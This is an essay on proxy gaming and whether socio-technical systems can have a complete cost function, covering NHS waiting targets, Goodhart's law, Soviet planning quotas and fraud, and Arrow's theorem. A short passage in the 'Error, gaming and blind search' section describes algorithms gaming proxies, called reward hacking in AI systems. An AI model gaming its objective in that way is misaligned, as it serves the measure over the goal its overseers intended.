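# Proxy gaming and whether complex socio-technical systems can have a complete cost function

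## Proxies, cost functions and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming means improving a measured quantity in ways that do not serve the purpose it was chosen for. The problem arises wherever people use numbers to steer something complicated, whether a ministry sets a waiting-time target for hospitals or an engineer writes the score that a learning algorithm optimises. Most of the systems discussed here are socio-technical, meaning that they combine people, institutions and technology whose behaviour depends on one another, as in an economy or a health service.

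A cost function assigns each possible state of a system a number that its user tries to minimise. An objective, utility or reward function assigns a number to maximise instead. The goal is what the person setting the function wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Usually nobody can measure it in full, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity, in its place. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises this. The goal G assigns a number G(s) to each state s in the set S of possible states. The regulator lacks the knowledge to act on G and acts on a measure M(s) instead, for instance by accepting only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold c. The gap between G and M then matters, as does how it changes under optimisation pressure, which is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise M.

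The goal of hospital accident and emergency (A&E) departments in England, for example, is good care for their patients. The proxy is the share of patients they discharge, transfer or admit within four hours. The target is 95%, which hospitals have not met since 2013/14. The figure for 2025/26 was 74.9%, according to National Audit Office data in LBC's *More than 1.7m waited over 12 hours in A&E last year* (2026). The proxy is a reasonable one. The auditors noted that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who wait two, though some of that difference may be because the people who waited longer were more ill to begin with.

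But a four-hour threshold treats a five-hour wait the same as a twenty-hour wait. Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, have 100 patients each. At Northside, 75 patients leave within four hours and 25 wait five hours. At Southside, 78 leave within four hours and 22 wait twenty hours. Southside scores better, 78% against 75%, although its patients spent a total of 352 hours beyond the limit, compared with 25 at Northside. The length of a wait after the fourth hour is an omitted feature, meaning something that matters to the goal but is not part of the proxy.

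Real figures have diverged in this way. In January 2026, 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after the decision to admit them, the most since monthly records began in 2010. Yet The Independent's *Long waits in A&E rise sharply* (2026) reports that four-hour performance over the winter was 73.5%, up from 72.1% a year earlier. By March the four-hour figure had reached 77.1%, which NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) presented as the best since July 2021. These figures are not evidence of gaming. A department would be gaming the target if it moved patients to a corridor at three hours fifty-five only to stop the clock. It would be proxy failure if pushing the figure up any further left patients worse off.

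### Goodhart's remark and the monetary targets

The best-known statement of the problem is named after Charles Goodhart, who was a monetary economist at the Bank of England. In the 1960s, official ceilings limited what British banks could lend, and the large London banks ran a cartel. Under those conditions, the Bank's economists found fairly steady relationships between the stock of money, interest rates and national income. One of them judged the equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", a verdict that Hacche quotes and then re-examines in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. In 1971 the authorities abolished both the ceilings and the cartel, a reform that Goodhart (2014) describes as an insider in *Competition and Credit Control*. Banks could now bid for deposits, and M3, a broad measure of money that includes those deposits, grew much faster than incomes.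 From then on the 1960s equations "proved useless", as Fforde, a senior Bank official, wrote in *Setting monetary objectives*, a paper for a 1982 conference.

Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later first-person account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He had noticed that central banks tended to choose whichever measure of money had tracked incomes best, and that its link with incomes then seemed to break down more than that of the other measures.

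This can happen without anyone cheating. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes a fuller statement in which Goodhart explains that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their time, so they may not hold once the policy changes. The American economist Robert Lucas made nearly the same point, now known as the Lucas critique, but he added that forecasters can model how people will react to the new policy instead of extrapolating from behaviour under the old one. Goodhart also noticed that authorities that have announced a target want to show success, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim it.

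Britain began publishing monetary targets after the remark. The Labour government announced the first in July 1976, and in 1980 the Conservatives put multi-year targets for £M3, the sterling part of M3, at the centre of their economic strategy. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) recounts that the government cut interest rates three months later, although £M3 was still overshooting. Part of the overshoot was an artefact of the "corset", a direct control on the banks that had pushed lending into channels £M3 did not count. The control had thus partly produced what Fforde calls "cosmetic" manipulation of the target. When it ended in June 1980, the business returned to the banks and £M3 jumped. Companies in a steep recession were also borrowing heavily, which raised £M3 further. Fforde thought that forcing £M3 back into its range would have risked severe and immediate harm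 to the economy. By 1982 the target covered three measures of money. Hotson dates the end of published targets to 1987, although that March's Budget speech (Hansard, 1987) still set a range of 2 to 6 per cent for M0, a narrow measure.

The British episode is good evidence that statistical relationships change when the rules change, but weaker evidence for the claim in Goodhart's law that targeting a measure ruins it. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the period, the relationship between incomes and the narrow measure M1 survived the 1970s, while the relationship between inflation and £M3, which the government targeted, did not. However, the M3 equations had failed straight after the 1971 reform, before M3 became even an informal constraint on policy, and broad money was more exposed to changes in banking whether or not anyone targeted it. Fforde did not think M1 had performed any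 better recently. Hotson, who worked at the Bank at the time, insists that the British targets never rested on a stable equation and served mainly to restrain public spending.

### Campbell, Kerr and Strathern

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Campbell (1976) drew on the evaluation of social programmes to state two "pessimistic laws". The more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

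Campbell's police example includes damage to the process itself, which Goodhart's remark does not mention. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which distorted the rate. They could also offer leniency to burglars who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, so a suspect who admitted more crimes might receive a lighter sentence. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that burglars had not committed some of the crimes they confessed to. In Texarkana, firms whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell conceded that such evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". Scholars have argued over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell before Goodhart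 and treats the two as independent, while Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of Steven Kerr's 1975 management article, collects examples of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while wanting another. An American insurer judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when an insurer pays too little but not when it pays too much, so new staff soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Another case is less convincing. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of 598 proceedings in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Without the rate under equal fees, we cannot tell how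 much of this result the fees explain.

The causes Kerr lists include a fascination with "objective" criteria, too much attention to the visible parts of a job, and hypocrisy, since the people in charge are sometimes getting what they want and only claim to want something else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do so. A mismatch between the reward and the stated purpose therefore does not prove that the proxy is bad, because the stated purpose may not be the goal, or may be only one of the goals.

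The usually quoted version of Goodhart's law, that a measure that has become a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a lecture on the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997). She was adapting Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions are broader and much harsher than Goodhart's original, which described a tendency in statistical relationships. Taken literally, Strathern's wording means that every measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target. That is an overstatement, since the four-hour figure still distinguishes, however crudely, a department that sees people promptly from one that does not.

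### Error, gaming and blind search

A proxy can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. Campbell borrowed a distinction from older experimental psychology between variable error, which is unreliability, and constant error, which is bias. A clerk who logs arrivals a few minutes early or late at random introduces variable error, which shrinks when averaged over many patients. A hospital that starts the clock at registration instead of at the door introduces constant error, which an analyst can subtract if they know its size. Neither error grows merely because someone's pay depends on the figure. Even without gaming, though, anyone who picks the top scorers on a noisy measure selects for luck as well as merit.

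Deliberate gaming needs a person who has a reason to raise the measure and knows how to do so in a way that bypasses the goal. A better instrument doesn't prevent this, since the Texarkana test recorded the pupils' answers correctly. The remedy has to change what the person stands to gain or make the bypass harder. Intent can be hard to establish, though. The Texarkana contractors argued that the score on that one test was the agreed goal. NHS England paid hospital trusts £18.8 million between April and September 2025 for "validation" of their waiting lists, which means removing people who have died, recovered or no longer want treatment. The Independent reported that the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, had argued that a large part of the fall in the list was due to validation and other factors besides treatment. Removing people who have died makes a list more accurate, but paying for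 removals also rewards trusts for having a shorter list. Distinguishing correction from gaming would require checking who was removed and why.

An algorithm can game a proxy without any motive to do so. Suppose a hospital sets a scheduling program to maximise the share of patients who leave within four hours. Other things equal, the program will put a patient who has waited three and a half hours ahead of one who has waited six, because treating the six-hour patient can no longer raise the score. The program's objective doesn't include quality of care. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a more technical case from machine learning, in which a system fits a simple curve to data from the ordinary range of conditions and then searches for the states that score highest on the curve. The search moves out of that range, towards regions where the terms missing from the curve matter most. An appeal to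 professional duty may restrain a doctor but won't affect such a program, so its designer has to change the objective or limit the search.

"Gaming" a proxy can be deliberate or unintentional, since the word refers to the means and not the motive. When an AI system does it, it is usually called reward hacking. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that cause proxies to fail, only one of which requires another party with its own aims.

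### What a complete cost function would have to do

An obvious response is to write a better function, one that leaves no gap to exploit. Whether anyone could do so depends on what "complete" means, and the word can carry four separate demands:

1. The function includes every feature of the system that matters to the goal.
2. It fixes every trade-off, so that for any two states it settles which is better, or that they are equally good.
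3. Someone can compute it from data that they can obtain.
4. It stays right as the system reacts to it.

A cost function is complete in the full sense when it meets all four. Meeting one does little towards meeting the next, as the A&E target shows. A ministry could repair the formula's coverage by adding deaths, readmissions, pain and the length of every wait. It would then have to decide how many hours of waiting by people with sprained wrists outweigh one late diagnosis of a stroke. Official goals tend to leave such priorities out because, as Kerr explains, a politician who spells out which aims will give way loses support. Even with the weights settled, hospital records would contain little information about pain, much as a university can document its professors' publications more easily than their teaching. And even if the records were perfect, staff would still adjust their work to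 the new formula, which might then no longer suit the way they work.

Arguments against completeness therefore target different requirements. The case against central economic planning mainly concerns whether the data can be obtained, moral disagreement concerns trade-offs, the length of any full description concerns coverage, and Goodhart's and Campbell's arguments concern stability. A complete function must meet every requirement, so one sound argument is enough to defeat completeness, while fixing one problem leaves the others in place. Better sensors, for example, do not settle a disagreement over values, and agreement on values does not stop a police department from losing complaints. Some of the arguments show only that the work would cost too much at present, which cheaper computing could change, while others show that no amount of computing would be enough.

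An objective can fall short on all four counts and still be good enough for a limited use. Kerr allows that simple, quantifiable standards may succeed in "highly predictable areas" of an organisation. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence and not at the test. Hotson recalls that while the Bank of England's equations for broad money were failing, its most robust money equation was a statisticians' equation relating the demand for banknotes to consumer spending. The Bank used it to forecast how many notes its printing works in Essex would have to supply. Nobody was trying to control the economy with that equation, and people who held banknotes had no reason to react to it. £M3 was put to a more demanding use, as a target for economic policy. In 1980 officials coped with its failings by also looking at the exchange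 rate and the recession, and by cutting interest rates when the target alone did not justify a cut. That remedy works only while someone has the authority to disregard the target.

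## Writing one objective for a whole economy

The Soviet Union made the most ambitious attempt so far to run a society by targets. From the end of the 1920s until 1991, planners in Moscow set production quotas, ministries divided them among factories and farms, and a manager's pay and career depended on meeting them. Soviet mathematicians also worked out how planners could derive all these quotas from a single objective. The government never came close to adopting that scheme for the whole economy, so we can't know how well it would have worked. But the mathematics shows what anyone writing one objective for a society would have to supply, and the history of the quotas shows how people responded to them.

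### What Kantorovich's method needs

The scheme came from the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who devised linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion. Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 120 hours of labour. A sheet takes two metres and one hour, and a shirt takes one metre and two hours. If a sheet and a shirt are worth the same, the best plan is 40 of each, which uses all the cloth and labour. If a sheet is worth three times as much as a shirt, the best plan is 60 sheets and no shirts.

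For an economy, the problem is to choose a list of outputs y that maximises v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x. The vector v lists the weight on each output, x lists the available resources, and C records how much of each resource one unit of each output uses. The solution also gives a "shadow price" for every resource, which is the extra value that one more unit of it would add. In the workshop with equal weights, one more metre of cloth is worth a third of a sheet.

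In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012), an essay on a novel about the Soviet planners, the statistician Cosma Shalizi listed what planners need to optimize a whole economy. They need a weight for every good and service, and a full account of the resource constraints that limit what the economy can reach. They also need to know every way each plant could turn inputs into outputs, with goods categorized finely enough that all the items in a category are interchangeable. Kantorovich complained that the tables of the economist Wassily Leontief, which show how much each industry buys from the others, lumped too many goods together to be useful for planning. The planners also need an immense amount of computing time. They can tolerate random errors in the data, because some methods do well on average despite them. Lies are worse, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical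 way to deal with them.

Kantorovich avoided choosing the weights by maximising the output of a "given assortment", a list of goods in fixed proportions. If the workshop has to make one sheet for every shirt, it makes 40 of each, and if it has to make two sheets for every shirt, it makes 48 sheets and 24 shirts. Planners then don't need to decide what a shirt is worth, but they still have to pick the ratio, which determines how many people get a shirt. Planners could instead fix the outputs and minimise the resources used, but then they would have to decide how much cloth is worth an hour of labour.

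### The thousand-year calculation

In his best-known argument, Shalizi assumes the planners have their weights and asks how long a computer would take to work out the plan. The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. To account for transport, a plan must also distinguish a coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow. Allowing for a thousand locations, which Shalizi thought very conservative, gives 12 billion variables.

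At the time, the fastest methods with a guaranteed limit on the number of steps were interior-point algorithms. For n variables, m constraints and a tolerated error of ε, they need a number of steps at most proportional to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε). If m grows in step with n, the work grows roughly as n^3.5, so a thousand times as many variables means 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as much work. In 2012 a desktop computer running good commercial software needed a few minutes to solve a problem with about 12 million variables. Shalizi generously assumed one second, so the full plan, with a thousand times as many variables, would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

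Some of the planners' options for reducing the computation also looked unpromising. Reformers around Kantorovich hoped to compute only the shadow prices and let enterprises trade at them, but known methods of finding the prices take as much computation as finding the plan. Splitting the economy into independent problems would save much time, but the problems aren't independent, because all production draws on the same limited supply of labour. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, according to the formula, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

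These obstacles concern finding the best plan, which is much harder than scoring a plan already drawn up. To score a plan, a computer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. A cost function could therefore meet the requirement that someone can compute it and still be of little use for planning, because nobody can find the state that scores best.

### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Newer software has made the thousand-year figure out of date, at least for some problems. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google solver that improves a trial plan through many steps that each take little computation, mostly multiplications, and avoids the memory-intensive algebra of interior-point methods. It solved eight of eleven very large test problems to within 1% of the best possible value, each within six days on a single machine. The interior-point method of Gurobi,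 a leading commercial solver, ran out of memory on eight of the eleven, even with a terabyte available.

In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) spread this kind of method across many graphics processors (GPUs). They solved a problem with 1.2 billion variables in 9.9 minutes, which had taken the Google solver 21 hours on ordinary processors. Their largest problem had 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's hypothetical plan, and they solved it in about 32 minutes on 76 GPUs.

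The exponent of 3.5 was a worst-case guarantee for one family of methods, not a forecast of how long every large problem would take. Shalizi's point about rough answers is also less convincing now. Applegate and colleagues report that they could solve only two of the eleven problems without a technique that satisfies the constraints almost exactly but allows a slightly worse plan.

Still, the 13.6-billion-variable problem is far simpler than an economy. The artificial problem is to ship 34 commodities from factories through warehouses to stores, and nearly all of its variables represent possible routes. It has 2,040,170 constraints, exactly 60,005 per commodity, so apparently none of them links one commodity to another. If so, it is really 34 separate problems, whereas Shalizi said an economy is not separable. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Deza and colleagues needed eight GPUs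 and eight hours to solve a heat-source location problem with only 32 million variables, and they did not solve a harder version of the same size.

The theoretical bounds have improved too. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a paper on why capitalism persists, uses a newer bound under which the work grows roughly as n^2.37. At that rate, a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need about six days for 10 billion variables. But these bounds predict actual running times poorly. The same calculation with the older exponent gives about three billion years, whereas Shalizi estimated a thousand years from the speed of a real solver.

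Ova and Shalizi agree that non-convexity is a harder obstacle. In a convex problem, any mixture of two workable plans is also workable. The workshop can make 60 sheets or 60 shirts, so it can also make 30 of each. Fixed costs break this rule. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, a runway and most of its fuel however few people are on board, so planners can't get half the benefit of the route for half the resources. They have to decide whether to run it at all, and an economy involves a vast number of similar decisions about factories, railways and power stations. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. The ones that arise in planning might be easy, but Shalizi saw no reason to expect it. Markets don't solve them either. Where production has large fixed costs, markets tend to produce monopolies, and their outcomes depend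 on accidents of history. Non-convexity therefore counts against the claim that a planner could find the best plan, but it doesn't show that a market would do better than an imperfect plan.

### Planners' preferences

Even if the computing problem disappeared, someone would still have to supply v. A planner who set one weight every second, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to set 12 billion. Shalizi argues later in the essay that, in practice, planners would make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule.

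A firm avoids this task because it can look up what its goods sell for. Planners can't do the same because they set the prices themselves, and an instruction to maximise profit at those prices doesn't determine what the prices should be. Maximising profit also makes no sense for a whole economy, because profit is a claim on goods that other people produce.

The weights also express values, and people's values differ. Voting on plans runs into well-known paradoxes, and no citizen could study a plan with billions of entries. Citizens could vote on a summary, such as more housing and fewer tanks, but officials would then have to decide whether to build many small flats or fewer large ones, which is also a choice about values. A dictator would face the same problem, because one person has no real preferences about most of the economy and would have to leave the details to officials. Shalizi says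 nobody has found a solution but does not claim to have proved that none exists.

A plan that everyone supported could still disappoint them, because people are often wrong about what they will want. Planners would need feedback on their mistakes while carrying out the plan. Markets give producers this feedback through what sells and what doesn't. But markets also weight people's wants, counting them only as far as each person can pay. Shalizi objects to this weighting as strongly as to the planners'.

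### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920, long before anyone could run a linear programme on a computer, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally. If the state owns all the machines, mines and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether it is cheaper to make a pipe from copper or steel, because they don't know what the copper would be worth in other uses.

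The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each good, and enterprises would report what they would buy and make at those prices. The board would raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus until the two sides matched. As Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, points out, Lange accepted that planners need prices that reflect scarcity, and denied only that they need a market to get them. (The same paper's simulation, in which a planner outperforms a market, is weak evidence because only the planner uses the data on production.)

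Lange's board still needs an objective. *Planned Economies* (Shalizi, 2021), an annotated reading list, describes the board as adjusting prices until the result meets the planners' own aims. The board also needs honest, up-to-date answers from the enterprises, and Friedrich Hayek's reply focused on the planners' information.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) reconstructs Hayek's 1945 argument that no single mind holds the data that the planners' problem takes as given. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. A foreman may know, for instance, that one lathe overheats on a second shift, without ever having thought of it as data. These circumstances keep changing, so a report may be out of date by the time planners act on it. According to Hayek, prices get around this by condensing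 what many people know into a number. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing about the flood. Prices can do this only where there is competition and people can own property.

This argument concerns x and C, the resources and the production possibilities, as well as v. It therefore challenges the requirement that someone can compute the function from data they can obtain, and a faster computer would not answer it. It is weaker as a defence of markets. Prices convey some local knowledge, but they omit externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision, such as pollution. Hayek's argument also does not settle how far planning can go, since some knowledge is easier to collect than he supposed and some is harder.

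### How enterprises gamed the plan

Soviet planners had a more basic difficulty, because the people who held the information had good reasons to misreport it. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by a single percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. The planners could not specify millions of products individually, so they set most targets as broad totals, by value or by weight. Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because plans in tonnes rewarded weight, and that sheet glass was too heavy for the same reason. A thick sheet added more tonnes to the total, even when the customer needed a thin one.

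The most famous example, a nail factory that meets a target in tonnes by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. Ova wrongly attributes it to the Soviet archives. The cartoon was fair satire of a practice that readers would have recognised, but it does not record anything a factory did.

The archives do contain plenty of fraud. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied court and Communist Party records on *pripiski*, or "add-ons", the fictional goods that managers included in their reports. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported on the last day of August that it had met that month's plan, but it did not finish until 15 September. It then reported that it had met the September plan, which it did not finish until mid-October. The regional party knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The fraud probably came out because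 the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to grumble.

In that case the tanks were built, about two weeks late. Sometimes the goods were unusable. At the end of 1960, leaders in the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some had no roof. In the "Ryazan affair", the leader of a rural province promised enormous increases in meat deliveries as part of Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to catch up with the United States. Officials counted the same meat more than once as it passed between provinces, and counted future deliveries as if they had already happened. Farms also slaughtered livestock on a large scale, including horses, which produced real meat but used up animals they needed for later years. The double counting was gaming, while the slaughter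 looks like proxy failure.

It is hard to say how common large frauds were. Where Harrison's sources include a figure, the fraud covered about a quarter of the plan on average. Earlier researchers who interviewed Soviet émigrés concluded that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were rare because they were dangerous. The two findings are compatible, because Harrison's sources are files on cases that officials chose to pursue, which were probably the more serious ones.

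Managers could also game the system without lying about their output. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, describes how a factory that beat its target got praise and a bonus, but then a higher target in every later plan. It was safer to hide spare machines, materials and workers, and to produce just enough. When planners measured output by value, factories introduced "new" products and negotiated higher official prices for them, which raised measured output by changing the prices used as weights. The planners' data were therefore wrong about capacity, production and prices, and any programme that used them would have optimised an economy that differed from the real one.

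Planners responded by adding indicators, audits and penalties, much as someone might try to complete a cost function by adding omitted features one at a time. According to Harrison, every addition made the whole set harder to keep consistent and to enforce. A 1965 reform instead cut the number of controls, judged enterprises by what they sold rather than what they made, and promised more stable targets so that a good year would not lead to a harsher plan. The government pursued it vigorously at first but then ran into growing problems. Sales targets discourage making goods that nobody will buy, but they rely on official prices, which enterprises could still try to influence.

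### What AI could change

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives two ways AI could weaken Hayek's argument. AI may record local knowledge that people previously could not write down or hand over, and it lets a central office process far more information. Sensors on a lathe could show that it overheats without the foreman reporting it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. Hayek thought that such local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" (quoted in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Khaleej Times). That claim now looks too strong for facts about machines and inventories, which instruments can record.

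Ova treats the centre's dependence on what people choose to report as the main obstacle to central planning, one that would remain however powerful computers became. If exaggeration carries no penalty and a bigger claim brings a bigger allocation, every factory will say that it needs more steel. The planner can require factories to give something up for each claim, but that amounts to charging a price. An AI planner could try to predict what people want instead of asking them. But the data for such predictions come largely from people spending their own limited money, and abolishing prices would cut off those data. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of revealing preferences without binding budgets would refute it.

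Ova also cites a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. In general, no set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, while also giving both a reason to be honest, leaving each free to walk away and requiring no outside subsidy. Neither a plan nor haggling in a market can meet all these conditions, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two comes closer to this ideal.

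People also reveal preferences outside markets, for example through online ratings and recommendations. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), a reply to critics of the first essay, Shalizi agrees that these can help people decide which songs or documents deserve their attention. An extra copy of a song costs almost nothing, so everyone who wants one can have one, but an extra tractor uses steel and labour that could have made something else. A planner therefore needs to know what people would give up for the tractor, which a five-star rating doesn't measure.

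AI therefore helps most with computation and with facts that instruments can check. It helps less where people gain by misreporting their needs and costs, and it cannot settle whose preferences should count for more. Even if a model could fill in all 12 billion weights, the people living under the plan would still have to decide whether to accept them.

### Planning with a narrower objective

Planning can still work. Shalizi says Kantorovich's method works when planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope, and that they will be able to handle larger problems as computers improve. Firms plan all the time. A shipping company can use linear programming to route its vessels because it knows its ships and ports reasonably well and wants to cut its costs. Governments also have to plan roads, dams and power grids, which last too long and affect too many people to leave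 entirely to the market.

Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, proposes planning on a scale between a firm and a national economy. The state would plan only basic goods such as food, shelter and electricity, and would leave the rest to the market. Citizens would report what they need, factories would report what their production requires, and a computer would work out a new plan every night. In simulations, ordinary hardware could easily handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Samothrakis replies to Hayek that most people have similar priorities for necessities, and that these priorities change slowly enough to forecast.

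That reply is plausible for bread and electricity, though less so for clothes. The proposal also simplifies the computation by assuming, like Kantorovich with his given assortment, that someone has already decided what each group of citizens should receive. The computer then calculates the steel, flour and labour required. Shalizi had criticised a similar earlier scheme, by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, because it adds up the resources for a plan without choosing what to make or which method to use. A state that only wanted to guarantee a basic ration might accept that limitation. It would have more trouble with Samothrakis's assumption that everyone involved in the plan has an interest in cooperating. Soviet managers had no such interest, and a factory that reports its own flour requirements every morning has the same reason to exaggerate as they did.

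Profit is a clear objective for a firm largely because it is narrow. Shalizi calls it "both unambiguous and blinkered". A paper mill can compare two plans easily because its accounts leave out the river it pollutes. The pollution harms people downstream, and a government can tax or forbid it from outside the firm. A planner for the whole economy has no one outside the plan to do this, so the harms its objective leaves out fall on the people it is supposed to serve.

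## Fixing trade-offs when people disagree and values change

Even with perfect data and unlimited computing power, a health ministry writing its cost function would have to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, and the people it serves would disagree about that. It could ask them and combine their answers, but this can fail even with three people and three options.

Priya, Tom and Grace have enough money for one project: shorter waits in A&E, a stroke unit or a mental health clinic. They rank the projects from best to worst:

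- Priya: shorter waits, stroke unit, clinic
- Tom: stroke unit, clinic, shorter waits
- Grace: clinic, shorter waits, stroke unit

Priya and Grace prefer shorter waits to the stroke unit. Priya and Tom prefer the stroke unit to the clinic. Tom and Grace prefer the clinic to shorter waits. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No cost function can represent a cycle, because each project would need a lower cost than the next, and the last would need a lower cost than the first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

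The three could still hold two votes in a row, but then whoever sets the order chooses the winner. If they vote first between shorter waits and the stroke unit, shorter waits win but then lose to the clinic. If they vote first between the stroke unit and the clinic, the stroke unit wins but then loses to shorter waits.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a method of combining people's rankings might have to meet:

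1. Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they put z.

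Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options, no method meets all five. Majority voting fails only the second.

Arrow's theorem rules out a general method that uses only people's rankings and works for any set of opinions. The political scientist William Riker and others have concluded that the "will of the people" is an illusion, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Arrow was looking for a method that people could adopt before knowing anyone's preferences. A ministry that already knows what its citizens want needs a ranking only for those particular preferences, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

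### Ways round the theorem

People's opinions are sometimes simple enough for majority voting to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the only question is how much to spend, and each person likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always ranks the budgets consistently, and the median voter's favourite comes top. Given any three budgets, nobody puts the middle one last. Each of the three health projects is somebody's last choice, so the projects can't be arranged on a single scale in this way. There is some evidence that discussion moves preferences closer to this pattern, but a cost function for a whole health service covers many questions at once.

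Another way out is to give up the fifth condition, as the Borda count does. It awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. The one voter who prefers A then moves B from second place to last, and B drops to 9 points and loses, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. When critics pointed out this kind of gaming, Borda reportedly replied that the scheme was meant for honest people. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that if a rule picks a winner from people's rankings, has no dictator and allows three or more possible winners, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

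Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information the most promising escape. Suppose the three residents also state how strongly they feel, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Shorter waits | Stroke unit | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Grace | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 15 |

The circle has gone, and the stroke unit wins. But suppose Grace's feelings are twice as strong as the others', so that a 10 from Grace should count as 20. The totals become 16, 17 and 25, and the clinic wins. Grace's preferences are the same as before, and only their weight relative to the others' has changed. Amartya Sen proved that, in general, measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the impossibility unless someone can also compare those strengths between people.

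Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, which seems too strict, since triage nurses roughly compare strangers' pain every day. But the comparisons are judgements that even perfect hospital records would not settle, and someone also has to choose how to combine the scores. Adding them up favours the stroke unit, while ranking projects by the worst-off person's score makes all three equal, because each leaves somebody at zero. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even if we can compare people's gains as well as their levels of wellbeing, the available rules must leave out a range of questions about distribution. And if people supply their own scores, they have the same reason to exaggerate as a Soviet factory manager asking for steel.

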